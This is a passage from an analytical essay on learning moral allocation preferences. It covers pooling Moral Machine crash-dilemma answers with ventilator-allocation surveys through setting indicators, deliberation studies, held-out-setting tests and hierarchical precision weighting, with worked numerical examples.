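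A dataset should also record the setting of each answer, so that a model can learn how the weights change between settings:

u = Σ (wₖ + s × vₖ)xₖ

Here s is 0 for a crash and 1 for a hospital, and vₖ is the change in feature k's weight from crashes to hospitals. If 75% of people favour the young in crashes and 60% do in hospitals (a hypothetical figure), the weight for youth is 1.10 in crashes and 0.41 in hospitals, so v for youth is −0.69. A developer with only crash data has s = 0 in every row and cannot estimate v. Recording the setting costs almost nothing, but it is useful only if somebody also pays to collect hospital answers.

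Deliberation could help people notice contradictions between their answers, and imagining themselves in either patient's place has brought young and old respondents closer to agreement about who should get a ventilator. But deliberation is slow, and many participants drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 completed all five sessions, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Organisers can also steer a discussion, so they would need to publish what they told participants and how opinions changed.

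The most direct check on transfer is to keep a whole allocation setting out of training, for example by training a model on crashes and kidney allocation and then testing it on ventilator allocation. The usual practice of setting aside a random fifth of the data would put all three settings in both the training and test data and hide a failure to transfer. The test would have to count answers that favor equal treatment, or the model could pass by reproducing forced choices. It also has to cover allocation specifically, because the language models that Hosseini and colleagues tested largely shared people's views on responsibility but not their allocation choices.

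No model should be expected to score 100% on such a test. If people repeat their usual answer to a controversial pair only 86% of the time, a model that always predicts each person's usual answer will still be wrong about 14% of the time. A high score would show only that the model predicts what people say. People who can be held accountable should decide separately whether a hospital should act on those predictions.

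### Keeping crash answers as one limited source

Developers have good reasons to keep the crash data. The Moral Machine is far larger than any ventilator survey and covers more countries, and its scenarios separate age from the chance of survival, which hospital records rarely do. The data can suggest which preferences vary between cultures and are worth asking about in medicine. They can also provide a rough starting estimate for features where other evidence agrees, such as the number of lives.

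The crash answers could overwhelm better evidence because there are so many of them. If a developer pools 39.6 million crash answers with 10,000 answers about ventilators and ignores which setting each answer came from, the ventilator answers make up 0.025% of the data and have practically no influence.

A hierarchical model can avoid this by treating settings roughly as Kim and colleagues treated people, as related but different. Suppose the crash weight for youth is 1.10 and the developer thinks the hospital weight could easily be a whole point higher or lower (a standard deviation of 1). A survey of about 400 people then finds that 60% favour the younger ventilator patient, which gives a weight of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.1. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives:

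(1 × 1.10 + 100 × 0.41) / 101 ≈ 0.41

The 400 hospital answers almost completely replace the estimate from millions of crash answers. Without them, the model would keep the estimate of 1.10, but with so much uncertainty that the true weight could plausibly be negative. Software that picks the patient with the higher score would ignore that uncertainty and choose the younger patient every time. It would need an instruction to refer such cases to a person or a lottery until somebody had asked people about ventilators.
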